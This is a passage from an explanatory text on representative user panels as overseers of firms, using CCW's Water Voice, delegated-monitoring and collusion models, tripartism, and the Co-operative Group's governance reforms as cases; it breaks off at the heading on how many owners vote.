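# Representative user and public panels as overseers of firms they do not own

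## What a representative panel is and why users need one

A representative panel is a standing group of people who do not own a firm but question or check it on behalf of a larger population. The Consumer Council for Water (CCW), the public body that speaks for water customers in England and Wales, convened one such panel. On 2 February 2026, seven of the panel's members met in Tunbridge Wells to question David Hinton, then chief executive of South East Water, about an outage that had cut off thousands of homes and businesses late in 2025. They asked why the company's messages had contradicted each other and whether anyone could have foreseen the fault. According to CCW, the company then had to write an action plan and get the panel's approval before publishing it.

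### The agency problem

Economists call the difficulty behind such a meeting an agency problem, the loss that arises when people who decide for others have different interests from them and know more. The people whose interests are at stake are the principals, whoever decides for them is the agent, and anyone who watches the agent on their behalf is a monitor. In Tunbridge Wells the customers were the principals, Hinton and his managers were the agents, and the panel was the monitor.

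This stretches the textbook case a little, because in company law managers answer to shareholders, and customers never appointed Hinton. Customers are principals only in the looser sense that they pay for his decisions and live with them. Shareholders and customers can want different things from the same manager, since a pound paid out as a dividend cannot also buy a spare pump. Managers who serve their shareholders faithfully may still serve customers badly, and a monitor who works for the shareholders has no reason to object. In November 2026 CCW blamed a "power imbalance" for letting water companies and investors put their own interests ahead of customers'. CCW's job is to represent customers, so its view is to be expected, but the public appears to agree. CIWEM's *Emma Clancy*, an interview with a former chief executive of CCW, opens with a survey for the regulator Ofwat in which people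 thought shareholders came first.

### Why users cannot easily do the checking themselves

Each user has a small stake. The average water and sewerage bill rose by about £33 in April 2026, to £639, according to CCW's *Fairer and consistent support needed to help households*. A customer who spent months studying company accounts and licence conditions, and persuaded the industry to drop the whole increase, would have saved £33. Every neighbour would have saved the same without doing any work, which economists call free-riding. So most people don't try. Clancy responded to the survey by saying that public engagement with water companies is low. The stake can become large overnight. More than half of the people affected by the disruption told CCW that they now store bottled water at home. But nobody knows beforehand which households a failure will affect, and checking afterwards is too late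 to prevent it.

Users also cannot see inside the firm. In the transcript of CCW's *Ad hoc Accountability Session for South East Water* (2026), the company's head of communications admitted to seven different restoration times. Hinton explained that the early ones had assumed that whatever the engineers tried next would work. Customers had no way of knowing whether a restoration time was based on a diagnosis or on hope.

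A shop notices when dissatisfied customers go elsewhere. Households in England and Wales cannot choose their water company, so Thames Water's household customers could not switch supplier even though it came last for trust in CCW's latest annual survey, with 4.74 out of 10. Customers' ability to leave varies a good deal between industries. Lottery players can stop buying tickets, and that threat puts some of the same pressure on the operator as a monitor would, although a player who leaves without explanation tells the operator little about what went wrong.

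Finally, users have no vote. *Critical Friends* (Forstater, Dupré et al., 2007), a report on corporate panels from AccountAbility and the consultancy Utopies, rates the groups around a company by how much formal influence they have over its decisions and how well they are organised. Shareholders, banks and regulators score high on both. Unions and campaigning charities are organised but must usually rely on pressure. Consumers are among the groups that the report finds hard to bring into any formal representative body.

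A panel is a form of delegated monitoring, in which many people rely on one body to check a firm instead of each checking it themselves or nobody checking it. It gives a few users a reason to read up on the firm and a forum where managers must answer their questions. It also creates another agent, and the expense of making sure that agent is reliable is called the delegation cost.

### Users, public and stakeholders

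A user panel draws its members from the firm's customers or users. CCW's Water Voice scheme, for example, has 16 user panels, one for each water company in England and Wales, each with around 50 household customers. A public panel draws on the whole population, including people who do not use the product. The difference matters when a firm harms people who are not its customers. A holidaymaker who swims near a sewage outfall may buy water from another company, and so would not be eligible for the local user panel.

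A stakeholder panel consists of people from organised interests, such as charities, unions or local authorities. The British government's planned regional water councils would be close to this type. *Communities to get a stronger say over billions of pounds*, an announcement by the environment department (Defra), describes eight councils in which local leaders, customers and businesses would set priorities for investment.

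Forstater and colleagues use "stakeholder panel" more broadly, to mean any group of experts, stakeholders or representatives that a company invites to examine its conduct and produce something the company has promised to respond to. Many of the panels they describe contain experts who speak only for themselves. The members of the panel at the telecommunications company BT, for instance, were well-known figures in corporate responsibility, and nobody treated them as representatives. Such experts may give excellent advice, but their expertise is not evidence of what users want.

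### Four things that are not panels

Consultations and surveys collect opinions, and a large survey does this better than any panel. CCW's *Trust in water companies hits a new low* reports that average trust fell from 6.28 to 6.07 out of 10, based on a survey of more than 3,500 household bill payers. A panel of fifty cannot detect a change that small. Even if its members were selected at random, its margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be about 14 percentage points either way.

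Panel members' views also change as they learn. In CCW's *Water Voice* (2026), a report on the first six months, the share of panellists who trusted their company rose from 48% in November to 54% in March, then fell to 49% in April. CCW suggests that engagement and visible accountability may be improving perceptions. If that is right, the panellists' views are becoming less like those of the customers they represent, who attended no sessions. Company managers similarly told Forstater and colleagues that panellists who come to understand the industry stop thinking like "the man in the street". The advantage of a panel is that its members can hear an answer, find it inadequate and ask again six months later, which survey respondents cannot do.

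**Expert audit** means checking records or systems against a standard. None of the panels in *Critical Friends* did this in any detail. Shell's head of sustainable development told the researchers that auditors had been valuable while the company was putting its data in order but became less useful afterwards, when he wanted people who would challenge how the company handled the issues. Auditing and challenging need different skills. At Tunbridge Wells, the chair opened by saying that the session was not a technical inquiry. Seven customers could ask whether the fault was foreseeable, but they could not investigate the plant themselves.

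**Regulators** have legal force. Before the panel met, Ofwat, the economic regulator of water in England and Wales, had opened an investigation into whether South East Water had complied with the licence condition on how it treats customers, a step CCW noted with approval. Ofwat had also recently secured more than £95 million in enforcement undertakings from three other companies. A panel has no such powers, and Water Voice relies on the regulator for some of its force. CCW's *Consumer panels*, the scheme's terms of reference, cites an Ofwat consultation of August 2025 for the duty on companies to send at least one senior executive.

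When several overseers act at once, it is hard to credit any of them with the result. MPs questioned Hinton on 14 April (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Reforming the water sector*, 2026), and by 8 May South East Water had written to them about his resignation (Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, *Correspondence from South East Water in relation to David Hinton resigning*, 2026). The panel, the regulator and Parliament had all been at work by then, so the sequence of events alone doesn't show what the panel contributed, if anything.

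**Seats on the board** carry a vote. Employees' representatives fill half of the supervisory board in large German companies, and the boards of French state-owned enterprises have included user groups. Directors share responsibility for the whole company, however, while panellists are free to speak for users alone. But panellists have less power. None of the companies that Forstater and colleagues studied had agreed to be bound by its panel's judgment. A Greenpeace France campaigner told them that panels would interest her only if they could block board decisions, or if companies turned the panels' expectations into precise plans. Others expected panels to lead to larger and more diverse boards.

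Existing panels combine these features in various ways. The corporate entries below describe the panels as they stood in 2007.

| Panel | Sector | Who sits | Who pays | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water Voice, England and Wales | Water | Around 50 household customers per company, recruited by quota | CCW, a public body, commissions the panels | Questioning executives on the record; requesting emergency sessions |
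| Tangguh Independent Advisory Panel | Gas (Indonesia) | Four independent public figures | BP, through a fund the panel controls | Access to all information it requests; unedited public reports |
| Camelot Player's Forum | Lottery (UK) | Players who mirror the population by region and demography | Camelot | Regular meetings with the marketing director |
| Lafarge Stakeholder Panel | Building materials | Ten people, among them unionists, charity directors and an investor | Lafarge | A critical statement in the company's own report |
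| Areva Stakeholders Sessions | Nuclear energy | Fourteen people, mostly from French organisations, names confidential | Areva | Written answers to its questions |

The powers in the last column allow a panel to see information, get an answer and publish, but not to overrule a manager.

### Where panels came from

Utilities have the longest history of such panels. When the British Parliament nationalised electricity and gas in the late 1940s, it gave consumers consultative councils. Loveday's *CCW launches new consumer panels to hold companies to account* notes that the water industry's customer committees were called Water Voice until 2005, and that CCW has now revived the name. In the intervening years, customer challenge groups (CCGs) represented customers' views when companies drew up their plans for the 2014 price review. CCWater's *Water customers expect impartial chairs and greater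 transparency from CCGs* reports that customers feared a chair paid by a water company would lose independence, and preferred to pay chairs through a levy on the whole industry.

People who lived near dangerous plants got panels after disasters. After the gas leak at Bhopal in 1984, North American chemical companies began forming community advisory panels around their factories. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, the United States Congress passed a law providing for citizens' councils in two Alaskan oil regions.

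Corporate stakeholder panels developed alongside these. Forstater and colleagues describe three waves. In the early 1990s, companies such as the chemicals manufacturer Dow sought advice from panels on environmental questions. From the middle of the decade, The Body Shop, Ben & Jerry's and several fair-trade firms asked panels to review their social reports. Professional assurance providers then took over much of that work, but companies returned to panels after finding that a report could be accurate and still leave out what outsiders cared about.

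*Critical Friends* is useful for its detail, but its verdict that "panels work" calls for some caution. Both organisations behind it had convened panels themselves, and the evidence is largely what companies and panellists told them. Few companies had assessed their panel's effect on anyone outside. At Lafarge, nearly all the executives surveyed felt that the panel had influenced them significantly on some issues, while most panellists felt unable to judge. EDF, the French electricity company, could point to one discussion that directly affected its strategy by leading it to adopt a public position on access to energy.

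### The decisions, in order

Forstater and colleagues advise companies to plan, set the rules, recruit members, support them and then measure success. They wrote for the firm that convenes a panel, so they begin with the firm's motives. A regulator or a group of users would begin with the problem that needs a monitor, and would then face these decisions:

1. Is a panel worth its cost? The carmaker PSA-Peugeot-Citroën considered one and declined, because it did not want to pick and choose between stakeholders. A survey, an auditor or ownership by the users may do the job better.
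2. What is the panel for, and what must the firm do in response? The answer has to come before recruitment, since people with a reputation to lose will want to know the terms before they join.
3. Who sits, and who chooses them?
4. Where do money, staff and information come from, and can the firm cut them off when the questions become awkward?
5. How will meetings run, and who will chase the promises afterwards?
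6. What would count as failure? This is best settled before the first meeting. One of the targets in CCW's terms of reference is that at least 80% of panel members should report a substantive response from the company. That is a fair test of a meeting, but a customer in Tunbridge Wells would also want to know whether the water stayed on.

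## Deciding whether a panel is worth its cost

A panel spares users the work of checking a firm, but users have no more reason to study the panel than they had to study the firm. Whether the panel is worth having therefore depends largely on how much users lose by delegating the checking to it.

### Free-riding

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group can fail to act even when every member would gain. He allowed for exceptions where one member gains enough to pay the full cost himself, or where an organisation attracts members with something only they can have, such as cheap insurance. A factory that buys a tenth of a town's water might well audit the supplier, and households would benefit for free, at least where they and the factory want the same thing.

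Shares and votes do not solve the problem. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed this for takeovers in 1980. Suppose a badly run company's shares trade at £60 and would be worth £100 under better managers. A bidder who plans to replace the managers offers £80. Each small shareholder reasons that his few shares will not decide the outcome, and that if the bid succeeds, keeping them will be worth more than selling at £80. They all refuse, and the bad managers stay. Members of a user-owned cooperative also have votes, but each has little reason to study how to use them.

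### Diamond's test for delegation

In 1984 the economist Douglas Diamond worked out when it pays a scattered group to leave the checking to one agent. He had banks in mind. Diamond (1996), in *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring*, gives a simplified version. A borrower takes money from *m* lenders, and monitoring him costs any one of them *K*. If nobody monitors, the lenders lose *S* between them. If they delegate, they pay *K* only once but take on a delegation cost, *D*. Delegation pays when

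K + D ≤ min[S, m × K]

The right-hand side is the cheaper of the two alternatives, which are that nobody monitors or that everybody does.

In Diamond's example, 10,000 people lend $100 each to a project that costs $1 million. It has an 80% chance of returning $1.4 million and otherwise returns $1 million, and only the borrower sees which. Lenders who asked for a share of the profits would get nothing, because he would report none. So they demand a fixed repayment and shut the business down if he pays less. The threat makes him pay when the project does well, but when it does badly he cannot pay in full, and the lenders destroy a business worth $1 million. This has a one in five chance of happening, so the expected loss, *S*, is $200,000. A lender who understood the business could accept the $1 million and leave it running, but acquiring that understanding would cost each lender $200, twice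 what they lent, or $2 million if all 10,000 did so.

A bank can monitor the borrower once on behalf of all the small lenders, who become its depositors. They cannot see whether the banker has checked anything, so they treat him much as they would have treated the borrower. He owes them a fixed sum, and they close the bank if he fails to pay it. With a single loan this achieves nothing, because in the bad case the banker collects $1 million, less than he owes, and the bank fails exactly as often as the business would have.

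With two loans to unrelated borrowers, a good loan can cover a bad one, so the bank fails only when both projects do badly. The chance of that is 4%, instead of 20% with one loan. The delegation cost is now about $101,000 a loan, roughly half of *S*. About $40,000 is the expected loss from the bank failing, and the other $61,000 is the profit the banker must expect in order to monitor. (Diamond's own total is higher because he counts the failure cost of both loans against one.) As the number of independent loans grows, shortfalls become rarer and both parts of the cost shrink towards zero. Diamond admits that this limit is unrealistic, because real borrowers tend to get into trouble together.

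The fixed promise matters as much as the number of loans, because it means a depositor only needs to know whether her money has arrived and doesn't need to know anything about the borrowers.

### Why a panel's delegation cost does not shrink

A panel watches one firm, so it resembles the bank with one loan, but it is worse placed than that bank in other ways. Panel members hold no financial claim on the firm, and if their work lowers bills, they save only what every other customer saves. They also promise customers nothing that is as easy to check as a bank balance. A year without complaints from the panel might mean that the firm behaved well or that the panel did not look.

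Running many panels does not reproduce the bank's advantage either. CCW can compare the work of its water panels, which should help it to spot a weak one. But a good panel in Kent does not help customers in Yorkshire whose panel is inactive, whereas a bank can use the returns on good loans to repay depositors when other loans fail. Martinez-Miera's lecture slides on banking, *Monitoring* (2025), list two further strengths of a specialist lender, expertise and a credible threat to go to court, but a panel of ordinary users usually has neither. The only advantage it shares with the bank is that it saves everyone from doing the same work.

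Unlike Diamond's banker, who works only for money, some panellists would do the job conscientiously for nothing, but users cannot tell beforehand which ones. Panels therefore need a substitute for the deposit contract, which gives the banker a reason to monitor. The usual candidates are publicity, rotation, reputation and re-election.

**Publicity** comes closest to a promise that outsiders can check. If a panel publishes each question, the firm's answer and what changed, anyone can see whether it asked about, for example, last winter's outage. Few users will read the record, since they can leave that to others, so the check depends on a journalist, a charity or a rival candidate who has their own reasons to read it.

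Rotation breaks up friendships, but it also removes the people who have learned how the firm works. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book on how governments enforce rules on business, describes this as a dilemma for inspectors. Repeated contact lets an inspector and a manager learn to trust each other, but also to learn whether the other would keep a corrupt bargain. The book draws on an earlier study of 96 Australian agencies, which found that they prosecuted less when they dealt with few companies, with a single industry, or with the same companies repeatedly. A panel attached to one firm meets all three conditions from the start. Friendly relations are therefore to be expected, and they are poor evidence either that the panel is effective or that the firm has captured it.

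**Reputation** gives a well-known panellist something to lose. Diamond likens a bankrupt borrower's loss of reputation to a penalty, and being exposed as a pushover might hurt a panel chair in the same way. The effect depends on whose opinion the chair cares about, since one who hopes for a seat on another company's panel may prefer to be known as reasonable. A household customer chosen from a market researcher's list has no public reputation to lose.

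Re-election lets users dismiss a panellist who has done nothing, but only if they notice. Voters have as little reason to study the panel's record as they had to study the firm's, so an uncontested election adds very little protection. Publicity should come first among these safeguards, because voters, rivals and future employers can act only on what they can see.

### A worked example

Suppose that a million users each lose £20 a year because a firm is careless or charges too much. Together they lose £20 million. A panel, with its staff and its safeguards, costs £2 million. Individual checking is out of the question: a user who could do the job single-handed for £1,000 would be spending fifty times what he loses. So the panel has to be better than nobody checking, and no panel recovers the whole loss. Write *L* for the total loss, *r* for the share the panel recovers, *c* for the chance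 that the firm captures it and *C* for its cost. If a captured panel recovers nothing, the panel pays when

(1 − c) × r × L ≥ C

| Assumption | Expected benefit to users | After paying for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers 15%, no risk of capture | £3.0 million | +£1.0 million |
| Recovers 10%, no risk of capture | £2.0 million | 0 |
| Recovers 15%, one chance in five of capture | £2.4 million | +£0.4 million |
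| Recovers 15%, one chance in three of capture | £2.0 million | 0 |
| Recovers 15%, no risk of capture, half as many users | £1.5 million | −£0.5 million |

At a recovery rate of 15%, the panel costs more than it returns once the chance of capture exceeds one third. That threshold may be too high, because a captured panel can do harm, for example by reassuring a regulator who would otherwise have investigated. If that harm came to £1 million a year, the threshold would fall to one quarter.

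The formula also gives the value of safeguards. With £3 million at stake, cutting the chance of capture from 30% to 20% is worth £300,000 a year. An independent secretariat that achieved this would be well worth paying for at £100,000, but not at £500,000.

Nobody knows the recovery rate in advance, and the companies that Forstater and colleagues studied had rarely measured any effect on outsiders, so it is easier to work backwards from the benefit the panel needs to provide. Here that is £2 a year for each user. The sponsor should probably fund the panel only if it can name at least one decision that could plausibly save each user that much and that managers might change if someone asked.

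Diamond's *S* is pure waste, the loss when lenders destroy a working business. But if a firm simply overcharges, the users' £20 million goes to shareholders. A panel that recovers £3 million has only moved that money back, and society is £2 million poorer for having paid for the panel. Users may reasonably not care about this, but a government spending taxpayers' money should. It has a better case for a panel when the loss comes from burst mains and cancelled appointments than when it comes from overcharging.

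### Collusion between the monitor and the firm

The example assumes a probability of capture without explaining how capture arises. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) explains this by putting a supervisor between the principal and the agent. The agent knows whether his task was easy or hard, but the principal sees only the result. When the task is easy, the agent can gain by working less and blaming the conditions. The supervisor sometimes finds proof that the task was easy. She cannot forge such proof, but she can hide it and report that she found nothing. The agent would pay her up to his full gain to do so.

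The principal can pay the supervisor at least as much for producing the proof as the agent would pay her for hiding it. Or he can redesign the agent's contract so that the excuse is worth less, though he then usually gets less work out of the agent. Either way, the principal is worse off even if the agent never pays a bribe. Tirole concluded more broadly that coalitions between supervisors and agents can greatly reduce both supervisors' effort and the information that reaches the top.

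In the worked example, the firm gains up to £3 million a year from the panel's silence. To outbid the firm, users would have to offer the panel's ten members £300,000 each to speak up, which would use up the whole £3 million they hoped to recover. The firm cannot easily spend that much on silence either, because bribery risks a scandal, and favours such as lunch and a tour of the treatment works are worth much less to a panellist than her silence is worth to the firm. So it is cheaper to restrict what the firm can give panel members than to compete with it.

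Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, consider an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor at all. They find that the principal can ignore this danger when monitoring costs little and is likely to turn something up. This is a reason to give panel members information in a form they can use, because a panel that has to fight for every document can give up without anyone noticing. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues (2005), in *Risk Averse Supervisors and the Efficiency of Collusion*, find that collusion costs more to prevent when the supervisor is more risk-averse. Cautious people want extra pay to accept a reward that depends on finding something. Bonuses for panellists would have this drawback and would also encourage members to invent grievances.

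The weak point of these models for panels is that they treat collusion as a trade, in which each side must trust the other to keep a secret bargain that no court would enforce. A panellist who has met the same hard-pressed managers eight times may go easy on them even if no one offers her anything, and a ban on gifts will not prevent that.

It is also unclear whether closeness is always bad. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) notes that an industry can help its regulators avoid unintended harm, and argues that whether a close relationship serves the public is an empirical question. Lawrence Baxter, writing about banks, doubts that one can always tell who has captured whom. In the example, *c* is therefore hard to estimate even after the event. A sponsor would do better to look for particular failures, such as questions the panel dropped without an answer, than to judge whether the panel has become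 too friendly.

### Tripartism

If one monitor can be won over, it may help to have another with a separate right to act. Ayres and Braithwaite (1991), in *Tripartism*, made this the basis of a proposal for business regulation. They wanted a public-interest group to join the regulator and the firm as a full third player, with three rights:

- access to all the information that the regulator has;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate;
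- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute the firm.

The simplest example in *Responsive Regulation* is safety at work. Elected union safety representatives would accompany the government inspector, question managers at the closing meeting and receive the inspection report. If they thought the inspector had wrongly let the firm off, they could prosecute it themselves. According to the book, most Australian states had recently moved in this direction.

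The argument depends mostly on legal standing. Suppose that a firm would gain £3 million from lax enforcement and that winning over any one overseer costs £1 million. If the regulator is the only overseer, the firm comes out £2 million ahead. If three other groups can also take the firm to court, it must win over all four bodies, which costs £4 million, more than it would gain. This calculation holds only if winning over one body does not make the next one cheaper, which may not be true if the same few people move between them. The argument also has limited application to most panels, because a panel without legal rights can embarrass the firm but cannot prosecute it when the regulator won't.

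Ayres and Braithwaite would allow a regulator some sympathy with the firm. In an example they borrow from the political scientist John Scholz, a factory can develop a cleaner process that removes 100 tons of sulphur for $2 million. If the regulator then also insists on the scrubber that the rules require, the total rises to 125 tons, but the factory pays $4 million. A factory that expects this will stick to the letter of the rules, which removes only 75 tons and costs it $3 million. A regulator who cares a little about the factory's costs will not make the extra demand, and both sides do better. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". It differs from letting the factory cheat, which removes only 50 tons. A panel could apply the same distinction by accepting a cheaper repair that works but not a broken promise.

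#### Who guards the guardians?

Public-interest groups can be captured too, and appointing a guardian for each guardian leads to an infinite regress. Ayres and Braithwaite instead propose "contestable guardianship", based on the theory that a monopolist will keep prices down if a competitor could easily enter the market. Similarly, a group's leaders will keep working for its members if rivals inside or outside the group can see what they agreed to, accuse them of selling out and take their place. This requires open information, real elections and room for new groups.

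They give an example from the early 1980s, when one of them worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations. The federation could afford to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. For some of the others, it declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body knew that the federation would probably hear about anything it tried to slip through. A threat to join can therefore help a group with a small budget oversee more committees than it can afford to sit on, although this example rests on an insider's account. They cite the political scientist Ross Cheit, who disagreed and thought that only actual participation counts. They also concede that few real markets are contestable. Several studies rejected the claim that airline routes are, though these had once looked like the best case.

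Ayres and Braithwaite call their argument "purely theoretical", and the evidence they discuss is mixed. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which bad enforcement might itself provoke, and that a right to complain falls far short of a right to take part in decisions. They expect groups with real power to become less combative, because their leaders can then show members results instead of gestures. That is plausible, but it can't be tested with Scholz's data.

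Other critics doubt that the groups would serve the public. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, an academic critique of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to improve the general welfare. *Empowering Stakeholders*, a law-review article on collaborative regulation, is less dismissive but finds that such schemes work only when the issues are local, the groups are willing to cooperate, and the mainstream groups can keep fringe groups out.

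The last condition conflicts with contestable guardianship, since a group that can exclude its rivals has less reason to fear them. The best compromise for a panel is probably to keep meetings small but make the record public, so that people without a seat can still challenge those who have one. In a web summary of *Responsive Regulation*, Braithwaite still argues that "money power" will capture regulation unless a third party is involved. His critics have not shown that two parties do better. But *Responsive Regulation* warns that tripartism will fail where the weaker side has no power base and no information, and many user panels start with neither.

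### When a panel is not worth having

**Users can switch easily.** If a customer can move to a comparable supplier for £5 worth of trouble, a firm that costs her £20 a year more than its rivals will lose her, so the loss that a panel could reduce falls to about £5 a user. Across the million users in the worked example, a 15% reduction would save £750,000, much less than the panel's £2 million cost. But switching protects customers only from faults they can see and compare, and it doesn't protect people who are not customers.

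If a regulator already sees the same facts and acts on them, only what the panel adds should count. Suppose the regulator alone would have recovered 10% of a £20 million loss, and the panel raises that to 15%. The panel has then added £1 million at a cost of £2 million. If the regulator has the facts but does nothing, a panel that can publish them, or better still go to court, may be worth a good deal. The sponsor should first check whether reforming the regulator would cost less.

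A panel can achieve little where the firm has no discretion. Managers cannot change a charge fixed by law or a safety procedure prescribed by their licence, however good the panel's questions are. The money would be better spent on making the case to whoever wrote the rule. Few firms lack discretion in everything, though. A water company that cannot alter its tariff can still decide how quickly to answer the telephone and whether to announce a restoration time before anyone has found the fault. If the firm controls only decisions like these, the panel should be small and cheap enough for them to justify its cost.

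## User ownership as the alternative

A panel can embarrass managers but cannot dismiss them. Users who owned the firm could dismiss managers through a board they elected, and no outside shareholders would profit from overcharging them. Anyone thinking of setting up a panel should therefore ask whether users would do better as owners.

### How a cooperative works

A consumer cooperative belongs to its customers, and a mutual, such as a building society, belongs to its savers and borrowers. Joining is usually cheap. In 2014, a £1 share was enough to join the Co-operative Group, Britain's largest consumer cooperative (Myners, 2014, *Report of the Independent Governance Review*). Each member normally has one vote, however much money she has put in, and her dividend depends on how much she buys. She cannot sell her membership, and if she leaves, she gets back what she paid in but no share of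 the business's current value.

The members elect a board, and the board appoints the chief executive. Large cooperatives often add a layer in between, either delegates who vote on behalf of a district or a members' council that questions the board. At the National Trust, a conservation charity with a large membership, the council also appoints the trustees who run the charity, according to the Trust's *Appointing Bodies*.

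### When users should own the firm

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann has the best-known account of why customers own some firms and investors own most of the others. *Ownership and Organizational Form* (2006) describes a trade-off between the costs of market contracting and the costs of ownership. People who deal with a firm without owning it bear the costs of contracting. *The ownership of firms* (2018), a summary of Hansmann's argument, lists these as market power, lock-in, unequal information and the risks of long-term contracts. Owners escape these costs but have to control the managers, agree among themselves and bear the losses. The cheapest arrangement minimizes the sum of the owners' costs of ownership and everyone else's costs of contracting.

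Suppose customers find it harder than investors to control managers, so that control would cost customers £6 million a year but investors only £2 million. Suppose also that investors who only lend to the firm bear contracting costs of £3 million. Whether customers or investors should own the firm then depends on how badly it could treat customers who did not own it.

| Firm | Owners | Cost of ownership | Others' cost of contracting | Total |
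|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local electricity network | Investors | £2m | £10m | £12m |
| Local electricity network | Customers | £6m | £3m | £9m |
| Grocer with rivals nearby | Investors | £2m | £1m | £3m |
| Grocer with rivals nearby | Customers | £6m | £3m | £9m |

On these invented figures, customers should own the network and investors should own the grocer. American practice roughly fits this reasoning. *Ownership of the firm*, a chapter in a book on corporate law, points out that consumer retail cooperatives are relatively rare in the United States, while businesses quite commonly own their wholesalers. A hardware shop that buys most of its stock from one wholesaler has far more reason to study that wholesaler than a household has to study a supermarket.

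Abrardi, Colombo and Mori add that customers who own a firm with market power will count their own savings from lower prices as well as the firm's profits when they set prices, which brings the firm's aims closer to society's. But they note that consumers are more scattered than investors and usually differ more in what they want. One director at the Co-operative Group told Myners that some colleagues wanted a dividend, some wanted low prices and others wanted "free range chickens".

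The purchase price is another obstacle. If a monopoly overcharges its customers by £12 million a year and investors expect a 6% return, the overcharging adds £200 million to the firm's value. Customers who borrowed that £200 million at 6% to buy the firm would pay £12 million a year in interest, as much as they had been overcharged, so they would gain little unless they also ran the firm better. Ownership is a much better bargain when users build the firm themselves, as American farmers did with electric cooperatives in the 1930s.

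### Monitoring without a share price

In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen distinguished managing a decision, which means proposing it and carrying it out, from controlling it, which means approving it and checking the results. They argued that when managers do not bear the cost of their own mistakes, somebody else should control their decisions.

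A listed company has two outside checks that supplement its board. The share price reflects how investors expect a decision to affect future profits, so even an owner who knows nothing about the business can see that something is wrong. A bidder can also buy the company and replace its board, unless the holdouts that Grossman and Hart described defeat the bid. A cooperative has neither check because it has no traded shares. Myners argued that this makes a good board more important in a cooperative, especially because a cooperative has few ways to raise new capital after a sudden loss.

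Fama and Jensen thought that savers can check a mutual's managers by withdrawing their money, which takes assets out of the managers' hands. They likened this to a partial takeover. The threat is real for a savings bank but weak for an electric cooperative, whose members would have to move house to leave.

It is unclear how much a share price adds in practice. The economist John Kay was a director of the Halifax when it was a building society and stayed on after it became a listed company in 1997. In *The Co-op's mistake was to detach responsibility from power*, he recalls that neither the members' votes nor, later, the shareholders' votes made him feel properly held to account. The Halifax later became part of HBOS, which needed a government-backed rescue in 2008 despite having a share price.

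### The Co-operative Group's crisis

In June 2013 the Co-operative Bank, then a subsidiary of the Co-operative Group, announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. The Group lost £2.5 billion that year. The bank and the Group commissioned a review from Sir Christopher Kelly, a former senior civil servant. Kelly (2014), in *Failings in management and governance*, traced much of the damage to the bank's merger with the Britannia Building Society in 2009. The bank took on £3.7 billion of Britannia's corporate loans, largely on commercial property, after only a cursory check. It allowed £284 million for losses on these loans, but by June 2013 it had recognised £802 million. A failed computer project, compensation for mis-sold insurance and poor capital planning added to the shortfall.

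The executives made these decisions, and neither the bank's board nor the Group's stopped them. Members had very little say over who sat on the Group's board. According to Myners, an ordinary member could vote only in the election for one of 48 area committees. The roughly 600 people on those committees, out of 8.1 million members, chose the regional boards and 15 "lay" directors of the Group. Five more directors came from independent cooperative societies. A newcomer needed at least five years to reach the Group's board, and lay directors also had to keep their seats on the lower bodies, so some faced an election every year.

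Both reviewers harshly criticised the lay directors' competence. In passages that Myners quotes with approval, Kelly wrote that a serious failure was almost inevitable because the elections did not require candidates to have the necessary skills. He thought the directors might represent members well and still be unable to oversee a £13 billion conglomerate. Myners found that most of them had no real commercial experience and that several could not follow discussions of finance. Some directors complained that managers had withheld information from them. Neither reviewer accepted this as an excuse, since directors are responsible for finding out what they need to know.

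Myners also rejected the movement's traditional remedy, training. He believed that only senior experience in a large organisation could prepare someone for such a board. In one of his examples, a lay director interrupted a discussion of an advertising campaign to ask whether a loaf of bread would cost the same in every store. Myners cites this as proof that the director was out of place, but it would have been a good question on a user panel.

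Myners wrote as a participant. He had joined the Group's board to carry out the review and resigned as a director after four months, amid a dispute over how it was run. Many of his most damaging anecdotes are anonymous. Inexperience also does not fully explain the trouble, because the boards of the Group's subsidiaries, including the bank's, had independent professionals on them, and the bank's board failed too. Kelly stressed that he was criticising a structure that dated only from 2001, and that there were other ways to run a cooperative.

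### A board and a council

Myners proposed splitting the lay directors' two jobs. A board of experienced directors would run the Group, with no seats set aside for lay members. A separate council of about 50 would question the board and speak for the membership. It would have its own secretariat, the power to commission research, and up to two of the five seats on the committee that proposed new directors. Every member would have a vote on the directors.

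John Thanassoulis, quoted in Warwick Business School's *Co-operative Group had poor strategic direction and made bad choices*, objected that without members on the board the independent directors would be "almost unassailable". The Group compromised. Its general meeting voted for reform in August 2014, and at the first annual meeting under the new rules members elected three member directors and one independent director, according to Mondaq's *One member one vote system used by members at Co-op Group AGM*. More than 90,000 people voted.

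The council now has 100 members, including some employees, and meets four times a year to question the business and contribute to its decisions, according to the Co-op Group's *Your Council, your voice*. Members serve for up to three years before standing again, according to Co-operative News. The council can also put motions to the annual meeting. In late 2025, council members asked shoppers at events around the country what they wanted. People in four cities asked for local produce and reliable supplies of essentials, Convenience Store (2026) reports. The council turned this into a motion for a "Member Essentials Basket", which 97% of voters supported in May 2026, according to the Co-op Group's *Co-op member-owners make their voices heard as part of today's AGM* (2026).

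It is hard to vote against affordable essentials, so that result is weak evidence of what would happen if the council and the board disagreed. A harder test came earlier in the year. LBC's *Co-op boss to quit after 'toxic culture' claims as £200m cost-cutting launched* (2026) describes a letter to the chair, reportedly sent on behalf of many senior managers, that complained of a culture of "fear and alienation". The company disputed the complaint. Its chief executive, Shirine Khoury-Haq, left in March and presented the timing as her own choice. Her departure followed a year in which a cyber attack had helped to turn a £45 million profit into a £126 million loss. The complaints that became public came from managers, who could see what was happening inside the firm, and not from the council.

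The Group chose Kate Allum, a member-nominated director, as interim chief executive. Her appointment suggests that the members' route to the board no longer produces only the kind of director Myners described, though it also made one of the members' monitors a manager. The chair left too, in August, as Harvey (2026) reported in *Debbie White steps down as chair of Co-op Group*.

### How many owners vote

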